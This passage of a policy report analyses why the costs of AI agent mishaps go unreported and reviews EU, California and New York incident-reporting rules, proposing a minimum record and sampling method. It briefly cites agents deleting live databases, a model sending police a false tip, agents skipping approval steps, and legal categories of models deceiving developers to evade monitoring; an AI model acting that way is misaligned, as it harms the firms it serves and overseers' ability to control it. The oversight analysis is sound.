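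Even if the firm finds the error, its records may not show that an agent made it. Most banks file AI risks under their existing categories of operational loss, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, provides an AI flag with its standard loss categories, but unless somebody sets it, a payment that an agent sent twice looks like any other processing error. A company may also attribute the error to a person, as Amazon did with the Cost Explorer outage. How often companies do this is unknown.

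Firms may never count the cost of repairs made by salaried staff. An engineer who spends an afternoon correcting invoices is paid the same as usual, so the firm receives no bill for the work. This is mostly inference, but de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues wrote in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (2003) that many banks had no internal database of past operational losses, which include fraud, system failures and processing errors. Those losses were much larger than the cost of correcting invoices, and a furniture firm is less likely than a bank to have such a database.

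A successful recovery can also make a mishap look as if it cost nothing, which may have happened with the furniture firm's restored database. None of the three companies that got their databases back after publicised deletions has published a cost, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that knows its loss may still have good reasons to hide it, since publishing the sum could worry customers and help anyone who wants to sue. Trout and colleagues note that many legal disputes are settled out of court and that others take months or years to resolve. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes protected customers from lawsuits by helping them hide damaging information. Lawyers may advise silence after agent mishaps in particular, but this is an inference, since such advice is normally confidential.

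Even shareholders may prefer secrecy if publicity would damage the company's reputation, according to Berlinger, Keresztúri and colleagues (2021) in *Press freedom and operational losses*. Employees often have no choice but to keep quiet. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on X about AI systems that seemed to deceive or work against their users, warns that confidentiality may stop professional developers from sharing transcripts. The people who do post tend to have technical skills, the freedom to share what happened, and a dramatic story.

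Journalists then choose among the stories that become public. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time magazine that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Submissions also depend on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions (84%), and that most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read.

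Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm that clearly involves AI and affects English speakers who can attract attention. Slow, widespread harm to people with few resources is the least likely to appear. The OECD's catalogue may add to this tilt. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that stays in the news for weeks can become several entries, while a mishap without coverage gets none. Most of the databases also have no field for cost, so even a recorded case may lack a figure.

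### A search of company filings

Companies listed in the United States must file reports that tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. For *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics worked with the IT services company HCLTech to look for AI incidents in these reports. As Alfi and Cone (2026) describe in *Mapping the unknown*, the team reviewed published material on AI risk in US finance, used a program to search the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) database of company filings, and compared existing schemes for classifying AI risks and costs.

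The search found no explicit references to AI incidents, according to HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, a summary of the joint report. The project therefore produced a way to classify costs instead of a total. It proposes five types of incident:

- operational failures
- errors in supporting decisions
- trading anomalies
- fraud and misuse
- compliance and privacy failures

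For each incident, a firm would also record the cause, the direct and indirect financial effects, the kind of AI, and the part of the business that used it. Alfi and Cone wrote in March 2026 that they had not yet tested the scheme with people in the industry.

They also wrote that the costs of AI misuse and malfunction are "real and growing", although nobody knows the total. That may be true, but a search that finds no incidents can't show a trend. It also doesn't show that American banks had no AI mishaps. The search might have missed a bank that reported a "processing error" without mentioning AI, and a bank with only small losses had no duty to report them.

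*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 annual reports, found that the share of companies' filings mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these mentions were generic, and a company can warn that its AI might make mistakes without saying whether any have happened.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the filings with known incidents. Of 9,001 incidents taken from three public databases, 1,901 involved a company that had made filings both before and after the event. Companies had reported only 33 of these 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the 1,901 cases, the filings checked before and after the event did not mention that type of risk. The incidents cover all kinds of AI and include discrimination and disinformation, so 1.7% is not a disclosure rate for agent mishaps. But it shows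 how rarely the company responsible for a particular AI failure tells investors about it.

Amazon and Apple seldom disclosed the relevant type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. A loss of $20 million is 0.2% of a $10 billion annual profit. If 500 companies with that profit each had one such loss and considered it immaterial, they would lose $10 billion in total, and their filings might mention none of it.

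A duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee a cost figure either. The SEC, for example, has required companies to report material cybersecurity incidents since 18 December 2023. By February 2025 only 26 companies had done so, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025), and companies said in a flurry of early filings that the incident had no material impact. Dale Peterson (2025), who tracks such filings, observes that companies now tend to report all except small incidents, but usually don't give the financial impact when an incident isn't material.

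### Insurers' missing records

Customers have to state a loss when they make an insurance claim, but insurers have few records of agent losses to share. Xu and colleagues had no claim histories to work with.

Cost figures are scarce partly because insurers often cover agents without meaning to. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent coverage", existing policies that neither price nor explicitly address that risk. If a customer claims for an agent's error under an ordinary professional liability policy, the insurer may record it as a professional error, and anyone searching for AI losses would miss the payment.

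The remaining information is scattered. Companies that build or use agents have detailed logs of their own failures but can't see anyone else's. Academic groups and non-profits can compare many cases, but only from public reports that lack the necessary detail. US law allows insurers to pool claims data, so Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers withhold it because they think it gives them an advantage over rivals. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021.

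Trout and many of his co-authors work in insurance, and his company underwrites AI risks. They would benefit from the shared database they recommend, but their admission that insurers lack data is credible because it doesn't flatter their industry.

### How publicity distorts the average

Suppose that of 1,000 mishaps, 900 cost $500 each, 90 cost $10,000 each and ten cost $1 million each. If the expensive ones are far more likely to become public, the public record will make them look much more common than they are.

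| Cost of each | Mishaps | True total | Chance of publicity | Expected published cases | Expected published losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 900 | $450,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 | $4.50 |
| $10,000 | 90 | $900,000 | 1 in 50 | 1.8 | $18,000 |
| $1 million | 10 | $10,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 | $5,000,000 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **$11,350,000** | | **about 7** | **about $5,018,000** |

The true average loss is $11,350, but the published cases average about $737,000, or 65 times as much. The record would be this misleading even if every published figure were accurate. The true average is itself higher than the typical loss, since nine out of ten mishaps cost only $500.

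Now suppose there are 100,000 small mishaps instead of 900, and everything else stays the same.

| | 900 small mishaps | 100,000 small mishaps |
|---|---|---|
| True total | $11.35 million | $60.9 million |
| True average | $11,350 | $608 |
| Expected published cases | about 7 | about 8 |
| Expected published losses | $5.02 million | $5.02 million |

The true total has risen by almost $50 million, while the expected published losses have risen by about $496. Someone who had only the published cases could not tell the two scenarios apart. Published cases therefore overstate the typical loss, and they can also leave out most of the total when small mishaps are common.

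Knowing how likely cases of each size are to become public would help researchers estimate only the larger losses. A researcher could count each published $1 million case as two cases and each published $10,000 case as 50. But each published $500 case would count as 100,000 cases, with a total cost of $50 million. In the second world, there is a 37% chance that no $500 case becomes public, and the researcher would then estimate the total cost of these cases at zero. There is an 18% chance that exactly two become public, and the estimate would then be $100 million.

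Researchers met the same problem with bank losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues used two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, compiled from news reports, court records and company filings. They reasoned that larger losses are more likely to become public:

share of published losses of size *x* ∝ *f*(*x*) × *G*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the actual frequency of losses of size *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the chance that a loss of that size becomes public. Correcting for *G* significantly reduced the estimate of how much capital a bank needs to cover such losses. The correction relied on an assumption about the shape of *f* and covered only losses above $1 million. There are too few published sums for agent mishaps to attempt even this limited correction.

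### Large losses can go missing too

Even large losses can go unpublished. Berlinger and colleagues studied 8,144 published operational losses, each above $100,000, from 132 countries between 2008 and 2019. In countries with a freer press, the public record contained more losses and larger ones. The researchers estimated that the public record may contain less than 53% of such losses worldwide by number and less than 13% by value. At exactly those limits, the average unpublished loss would be about 7.5 times the average published one.

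The estimate of hidden losses depends on a statistical model, and nobody can check those losses directly. Most are in countries with less press freedom, so the result may have little bearing on a Californian software company. It does suggest that an expensive agent mishap could stay secret in a country where journalists can't investigate companies.

A short record can also miss the largest losses because none has happened yet. This matters most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up most of the total. Suppose a $100 million mishap has a 10% chance of happening each year. That risk adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, nearly as much as all 1,000 mishaps in the first table. But a three-year record has a 73% chance of containing no such mishap, even if every loss becomes public. If the record contains one, the average cost of such mishaps over the three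 years will be more than $33 million a year.

Trout and colleagues think agent losses could develop this kind of tail. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues also say that the length of task agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so a record from three years ago describes agents that people trusted with much less.

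### Are the figures scarce because the losses are small?

A simpler explanation is that most agent mishaps cost very little, so few people publish the figures. Backups often work, and a company has no reason to calculate a loss of two hours' wages. An enormous loss at a listed company would also be hard to keep out of its filings for long, because hiding a material loss could lead to legal action. The Oxford Economics search, which found nothing, is some evidence that US financial firms have not had many such losses.

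Trout and colleagues provide a further argument for this view. They estimate that between 2023 and 2025, incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use would therefore have fallen by about 80% over the period, even though total incidents rose. But their index counts misuse and harmful outputs, not financial losses, and they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The ratio would also fall if use grew faster than journalists' capacity to report failures.

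In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, about 95 of 418 respondents reported a financial loss from an agent-related incident. Even allowing for the survey's biases, that is hard to reconcile with the view that there are hardly any losses to report. A weaker version of that view, that the typical loss is small, is probably right, but small losses can add up to a large total. The 100,000 minor mishaps in the second table cost $50 million altogether.

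A missing figure doesn't show whether an incident cost anything. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that when no cost is disclosed, they can't tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company didn't reveal the cost. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

Better evidence would come from companies chosen at random, whether or not they had ever reported a mishap. Investigators would need to search their agents' logs for silent errors as well as obvious failures, and estimate the cost of staff time that nobody had billed. If the losses were still small, the figures are scarce mainly because there is little to report. If investigators found large losses, or many small ones that added up, companies have been overlooking or hiding them. Insurers could run a similar check by reviewing ordinary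 claims to see how many involved an agent.

Confidential records can reveal losses that are missing from public ones, as research on banks shows. Large US banks have to report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve, including those that never reach the news. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) used these reports from 36 banking groups and found that those investing more in AI lost more. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment was associated with 24% higher operational losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median group. The extra losses came from frequent small incidents as well as rare severe ones.

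That result suggests that AI-related losses may not be trivial, but it isn't an estimate of what agents cost. McLemore and Mihov measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills, so they could not tell which losses an AI system had caused. Fraud by outsiders accounted for part of the increase, and much of the data probably predates today's agents. They found no significant link between AI investment and failures in executing and processing transactions, the category where an agent's mistaken payment would most likely appear.

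## What would reporting have to record, and do current rules require it?

A useful report on an agent's mishap needs about nine facts, most of which the company running the agent already has. As of December 2026, no AI law in the EU, California or New York requires a company to report all of them. These laws set high thresholds for reporting, place the duty on companies that develop AI rather than those that use it, and don't require reports to include the cost.

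### A minimum record

The table gives the nine facts for the furniture rental firm whose agent deleted its live order database. The losses come from the firm's accounts in the earlier invented example, and the new details are invented too.

| Field | Gap it closes | The furniture firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separates mishaps from attacks and misuse | Delete old test orders; no attacker |
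| Permissions | Shows whether narrower access would have prevented the harm | Intended: edit test orders. Actual: delete any order, through the manager's account |
| Last human check | Shows whether anyone could have refused | Manager approved a one-line plan, 14 actions before the deletion |
| Harmful action | Separates agents' actions from bad advice and near misses | One delete command that matched live orders as well as test orders |
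| Reversibility | Separates lasting losses from temporary ones | Midnight backup restored; clerks re-entered later orders by hand |
| Who bore the harm | Includes people outside the firm | The firm, and 23 customers with late deliveries |
| Hours of repair | Captures salaried work that nobody bills | 60 staff hours, plus a consultant |
| Gross and net loss | Gives costs that researchers can add up | Both between $5,000 and $50,000 |
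| Amount of agent use | Supplies the denominator for a rate | 4,000 tasks in the past 12 months |

Public information about permissions is especially poor. Kumar and colleagues could not establish which tools the agent had access to for any of their 487 records. The entry should record both the access the firm meant to give the agent and the access the agent actually had. At PocketOS, for example, a token created for managing web addresses could also delete live data.

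Under human approval, the entry should record what the person saw and how many actions the agent took afterwards. A simple "yes" would not be enough, because an approval step can fail in several ways. Wang and colleagues note that the agent may skip the step or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. The step may also not cover the operation that matters, or the approver may have stopped reading the requests. The furniture firm's manager saw only "delete old test orders", which did not show that the command would match live orders.

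The form also needs a rule on whether gross loss includes data restored from backup. Including it would raise the firm's gross loss from $10,000 to $60,000 and put the loss in a higher band. Excluding it, as the Basel Committee does for banks, is easier because nobody has to price the restored data.

Bands are quick to fill in and reveal little about a firm, but they are imprecise. If 100 firms each report a loss of $5,000 to $50,000, the total could be anywhere from $500,000 to $5 million. That may be acceptable for small losses, but firms should report an amount for the largest ones, because a top band of "over $5 million" would include both a $6 million loss and a $600 million loss.

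The amount of use is the hardest field to get right. Suppose 1,000 firms each give an agent 4,000 tasks a year, and 50 of the firms have one mishap each. The true rate is 50 in 4 million, or one in 80,000. If only the 50 firms with a mishap report their use, the rate appears to be 50 in 200,000, or one in 4,000, which is 20 times too high. To get the rate right, all firms must regularly report their total use, including those without mishaps.

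### Who has the information, and for how long

Often no single party can fill in the whole form. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) have information that others reporting an incident lack, such as the model's reasoning traces. The deployer knows what permissions the agent had and how many hours the repair took, while a customer or bystander knows their own loss. A shared case number would let each of them report separately without the same mishap being counted more than once. Ezell and colleagues would also include the exact version of the model and of each tool, so that investigators can group failures of the same system.

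Records of an incident can be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip only after 81 days, and one break-in during Anthropic's tests went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic still had the records of its tests, but a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed either event.

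Keeping all logs for years would harm users' privacy, because logs contain their prompts and personal details. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where a mishap is more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. They would allow redacted logs in the first report, and investigators could request fuller ones.

The first report will also often be wrong about the loss. PocketOS's founder would have reported three months of missing bookings on the Saturday and almost none on the Monday, and an insurer may take months to pay. The report therefore needs at least one update after the repair.

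### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. By the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
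- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum amount for property damage, so companies have to judge what counts as serious. The word "irreversible" could exclude an outage that engineers fix within hours.

The duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must notify the authorities in the country where the incident happened. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but the article doesn't require it to report the incident's financial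 cost.

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU had published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, Article 73 has practically nothing to apply to, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the postponed rules.

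The Omnibus also changed the reporting route for companies that develop both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it. Under the text on EUR-Lex, they will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. The European Commission released draft guidance and a draft form for Article 73 with its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), but the Future of Privacy Forum found that the final guidance was still missing in mid-2026.

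The second duty, in Article 55, requires developers of general-purpose models that the Act treats as a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not delay this duty, according to National Law Review. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

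A voluntary code of practice adds the details. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives its deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious damage to property. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must include:

- a timeline and the chain of events
- the harm and the people affected
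- the model's involvement
- corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause

Signatories must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Of the AI rules, this one comes closest to requiring the minimum record, and the updates could correct an alarming first report. A developer could mention a financial loss when describing the harm, but the list has no separate entry for the amount lost, the hours spent on repairs or how much the system was used.

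### California, New York and Washington

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

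- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), copies them or changes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

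A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

The thresholds for injury and money are therefore far apart. A company that loses control of its model has to report it if the model breaks one person's arm, but it doesn't have to report an agent accidentally destroying $900 million of data unless the model also deceived the company.

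The law's text on Counsel Stack requires a report to include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services has to give the legislature anonymised incident totals every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The totals needn't include losses.

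New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. They will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a deadline that Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes as one of the most contested points in the negotiations.

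Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, though bills are pending. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own, and New York's new AI office will have a similar power.

The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework that any government or database can adopt. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the EU intends to align its monitoring with this framework. The OECD's definition of an incident sets no minimum loss, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report.

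| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | Cost figure required? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, or serious harm of the kinds listed above | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | No | National authorities or the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | No | The AI Office |
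| California SB 53 | Injury through loss of control, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Developers of the largest models | No | A state office, which may pass it to the legislature or other authorities; exempt from the public-records law |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, partly on California's definitions | Developers of the most advanced models, from January 2027 | No | A state department |
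| OECD framework | Any actual harm | Anyone who chooses to | No | Whoever runs the database |

### Three mishaps and the reporting thresholds

None of these rules clearly required anyone to report the deletion at PocketOS, Amazon's fault of 2 March 2026 or the false police tip.

The agent at PocketOS was doing routine software work, which isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the reporting duty for high-risk systems had not yet begun. The deletion injured nobody, as far as the public accounts show, and its cost was far below California's $1 billion threshold. The rental firms' emergency work would have cost $100,000 at the higher of the two invented customer counts used earlier. The best argument for requiring a report is under Article 55, because the agent ran on one of Anthropic's most capable models. But Anthropic would have had to conclude that two days without recent bookings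 was serious harm to property, and it could reasonably have decided otherwise.

Amazon's fault led to 120,000 lost orders, but the highest estimate of the profit lost because of AI was about $2.6 million. California's threshold is more than 380 times that. Lost sales may not count as damage to property, and an internal tool that advises engineers is unlikely to be high-risk under EU law. The fact that a person acted on the tool's advice would not rule out reporting under EU law, because its definition includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly.

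California's rule concerns models that deceive their own developers, but the model that sent the false tip deceived the police. The known damage was probably a few hours of staff time. Anthropic informed the police, though none of these laws clearly required it to.

New York's law was not yet in force when any of the three cases occurred. The OECD framework could cover all three. PocketOS and Amazon would be incidents. The tip would also be an incident if wasted staff time or distress to the victim's family counts as harm, and otherwise perhaps a hazard.

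Lower reporting thresholds alone would not produce cost figures. If Anthropic had been required to report the deletion at PocketOS, it could have described what its model did, but the costs were in the accounts of PocketOS, Railway and the rental firms. A rule that requires loss reporting has to cover the organisations that run agents, or at least let developers request the figures from them.

### How other fields handle reporting

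Banks have dealt with part of the cost problem by setting a minimum size for the losses they record, which is €20,000 under the Basel Committee's standard. Members of the association ORX also share their loss records confidentially, so a bank can learn from errors that its competitors would not publish.

A minimum loss for reporting works well only if large losses make up most of the total. The earlier example had ten mishaps of $1 million, 90 of $10,000 and 900 of $500. With a €20,000 minimum, only the ten largest would be reported, but they account for 88% of the total loss. If there were 100,000 of the $500 mishaps instead of 900, the same ten would account for only 16%.

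The EU requires financial firms to estimate the cost of major computer incidents, but its AI Act has no such rule. The firms report these incidents on standard forms. A loss above €100,000 is one of the criteria for a major incident, and supervisors can ask a firm for its total yearly losses from such incidents. According to A&O Shearman, an AI incident in financial services requires an additional report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights. If a bank's agent paid a supplier €200,000 twice, the financial supervisor might learn the cost, but people tracking AI failures might not hear of the case.

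The US reporting rule for automated vehicle crashes applies if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, regardless of who was to blame, and the regulator publishes the data. A similar rule for agents could cover any loss above a threshold on a system that an agent had changed in the previous 24 hours. Amazon could then have reported the Cost Explorer outage, if the loss exceeded the threshold, without settling whether Kiro or a badly configured role was at fault. Some reported losses would have nothing to do with the agent, so researchers would still have to examine the causes.

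NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report aviation safety problems. To encourage reporting, NASA removes their names and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations. NASA merges multiple reports of the same event, but the reports can't show how often problems occur or reliably show whether they are becoming more common, because an airline with twice as many reports may just have pilots who are more willing to report. This approach would suit near misses involving AI agents, where learning the cause matters more than measuring the losses.

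Compulsory reporting can also distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues cite a public catalogue of data breaches whose compilers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. If only the developers of the largest models had to report agent mishaps, those models would appear to cause nearly all of them.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Reporting takes time, which especially burdens small firms. If the form takes two hours at $50 an hour, each report costs $100, which is two and a half times the price of a mistaken $40 purchase but about 1.5% of the furniture firm's $6,500 net loss. A $5,000 reporting threshold would remove most of the burden.

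Exempting small firms completely would go too far, because it would leave out firms like PocketOS. The amended AI Act offers a better model, since it lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million simplify their technical documentation but still requires them to produce it. A threshold set only in money can also miss incidents, because a firm that never prices its employees' time may think it has lost nothing. Adding a second trigger, such as 40 hours of repair work, would catch those cases.

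Legal exposure is a more serious objection, because a customer could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit. The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that companies in New York can qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the law doesn't let private individuals sue under it.

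These protections leave ordinary contract and negligence claims in place, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to disclose as little as possible. New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones encourage disclosure. Stronger immunity would probably bring in more reports, but it could deprive injured people of evidence. One compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and bills available to both sides.

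Companies also worry that reports will reveal weaknesses to attackers. California's law addresses this by barring the state from including in its yearly report any information that would compromise cybersecurity, trade secrets or public safety. But confidentiality can also keep other users from learning that they are at risk. Railway's other customers could check their own tokens because PocketOS's founder had described the problem publicly. Ezell and colleagues warn that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable if the reports stay inside the company.

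Most of the minimum record isn't sensitive in this way. The permissions and the harmful action are the fields most likely to help an attacker, so a regulator could withhold them until the company had repaired the weakness. The regulator could publish totals for losses, repair hours and reversibility immediately. If only one or two firms fell into a category, it would have to merge that category with another to avoid identifying them.

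### Sampling the small mishaps

Reporting thresholds prevent large numbers of trivial reports, but they also exclude small losses that may add up to a large total. Random sampling could estimate that total without requiring a report for every mistake.

Suppose agents do 50 million tasks a year, and 100,000 of these tasks end in a $500 mishap, for a total loss of $50 million. Investigators pick 20,000 tasks at random and check what happened. They should find about 40 mishaps:

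20,000 × (100,000 / 50,000,000) = 40

If they find exactly 40, the 95% confidence interval for the total loss is about $36 million to $68 million. An estimate from publicised cases would be much worse, and in the earlier example it had a 37% chance of being zero.

At 15 minutes a task, the review would take 5,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $60 an hour. An AI model could review the tasks first, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its records, but people would have to check a random share of those it marked harmless. They would also have to look beyond the logs, since an invoice that undercharges a customer by $6 can look normal. The law would have to require sampled companies to take part, or those with the worst records might refuse.

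Sampling is likely to miss rare disasters. If ten of the 50 million tasks each caused a $1 million loss, a sample of 20,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of including one. Regulators would therefore need to require reports of large losses and sample the small ones.

Both methods depend on knowing the total amount of agent use. It would be burdensome for every business that uses agents to count its tasks, but the companies that sell agents already measure use for billing. Since three companies supply the models behind most deployments, quarterly totals from a few sellers would cover much of the market. The sellers would first have to agree on what counts as a task, because even a single company may use several units. Anthropic, for example, has published rates per completion, per session and per test run.
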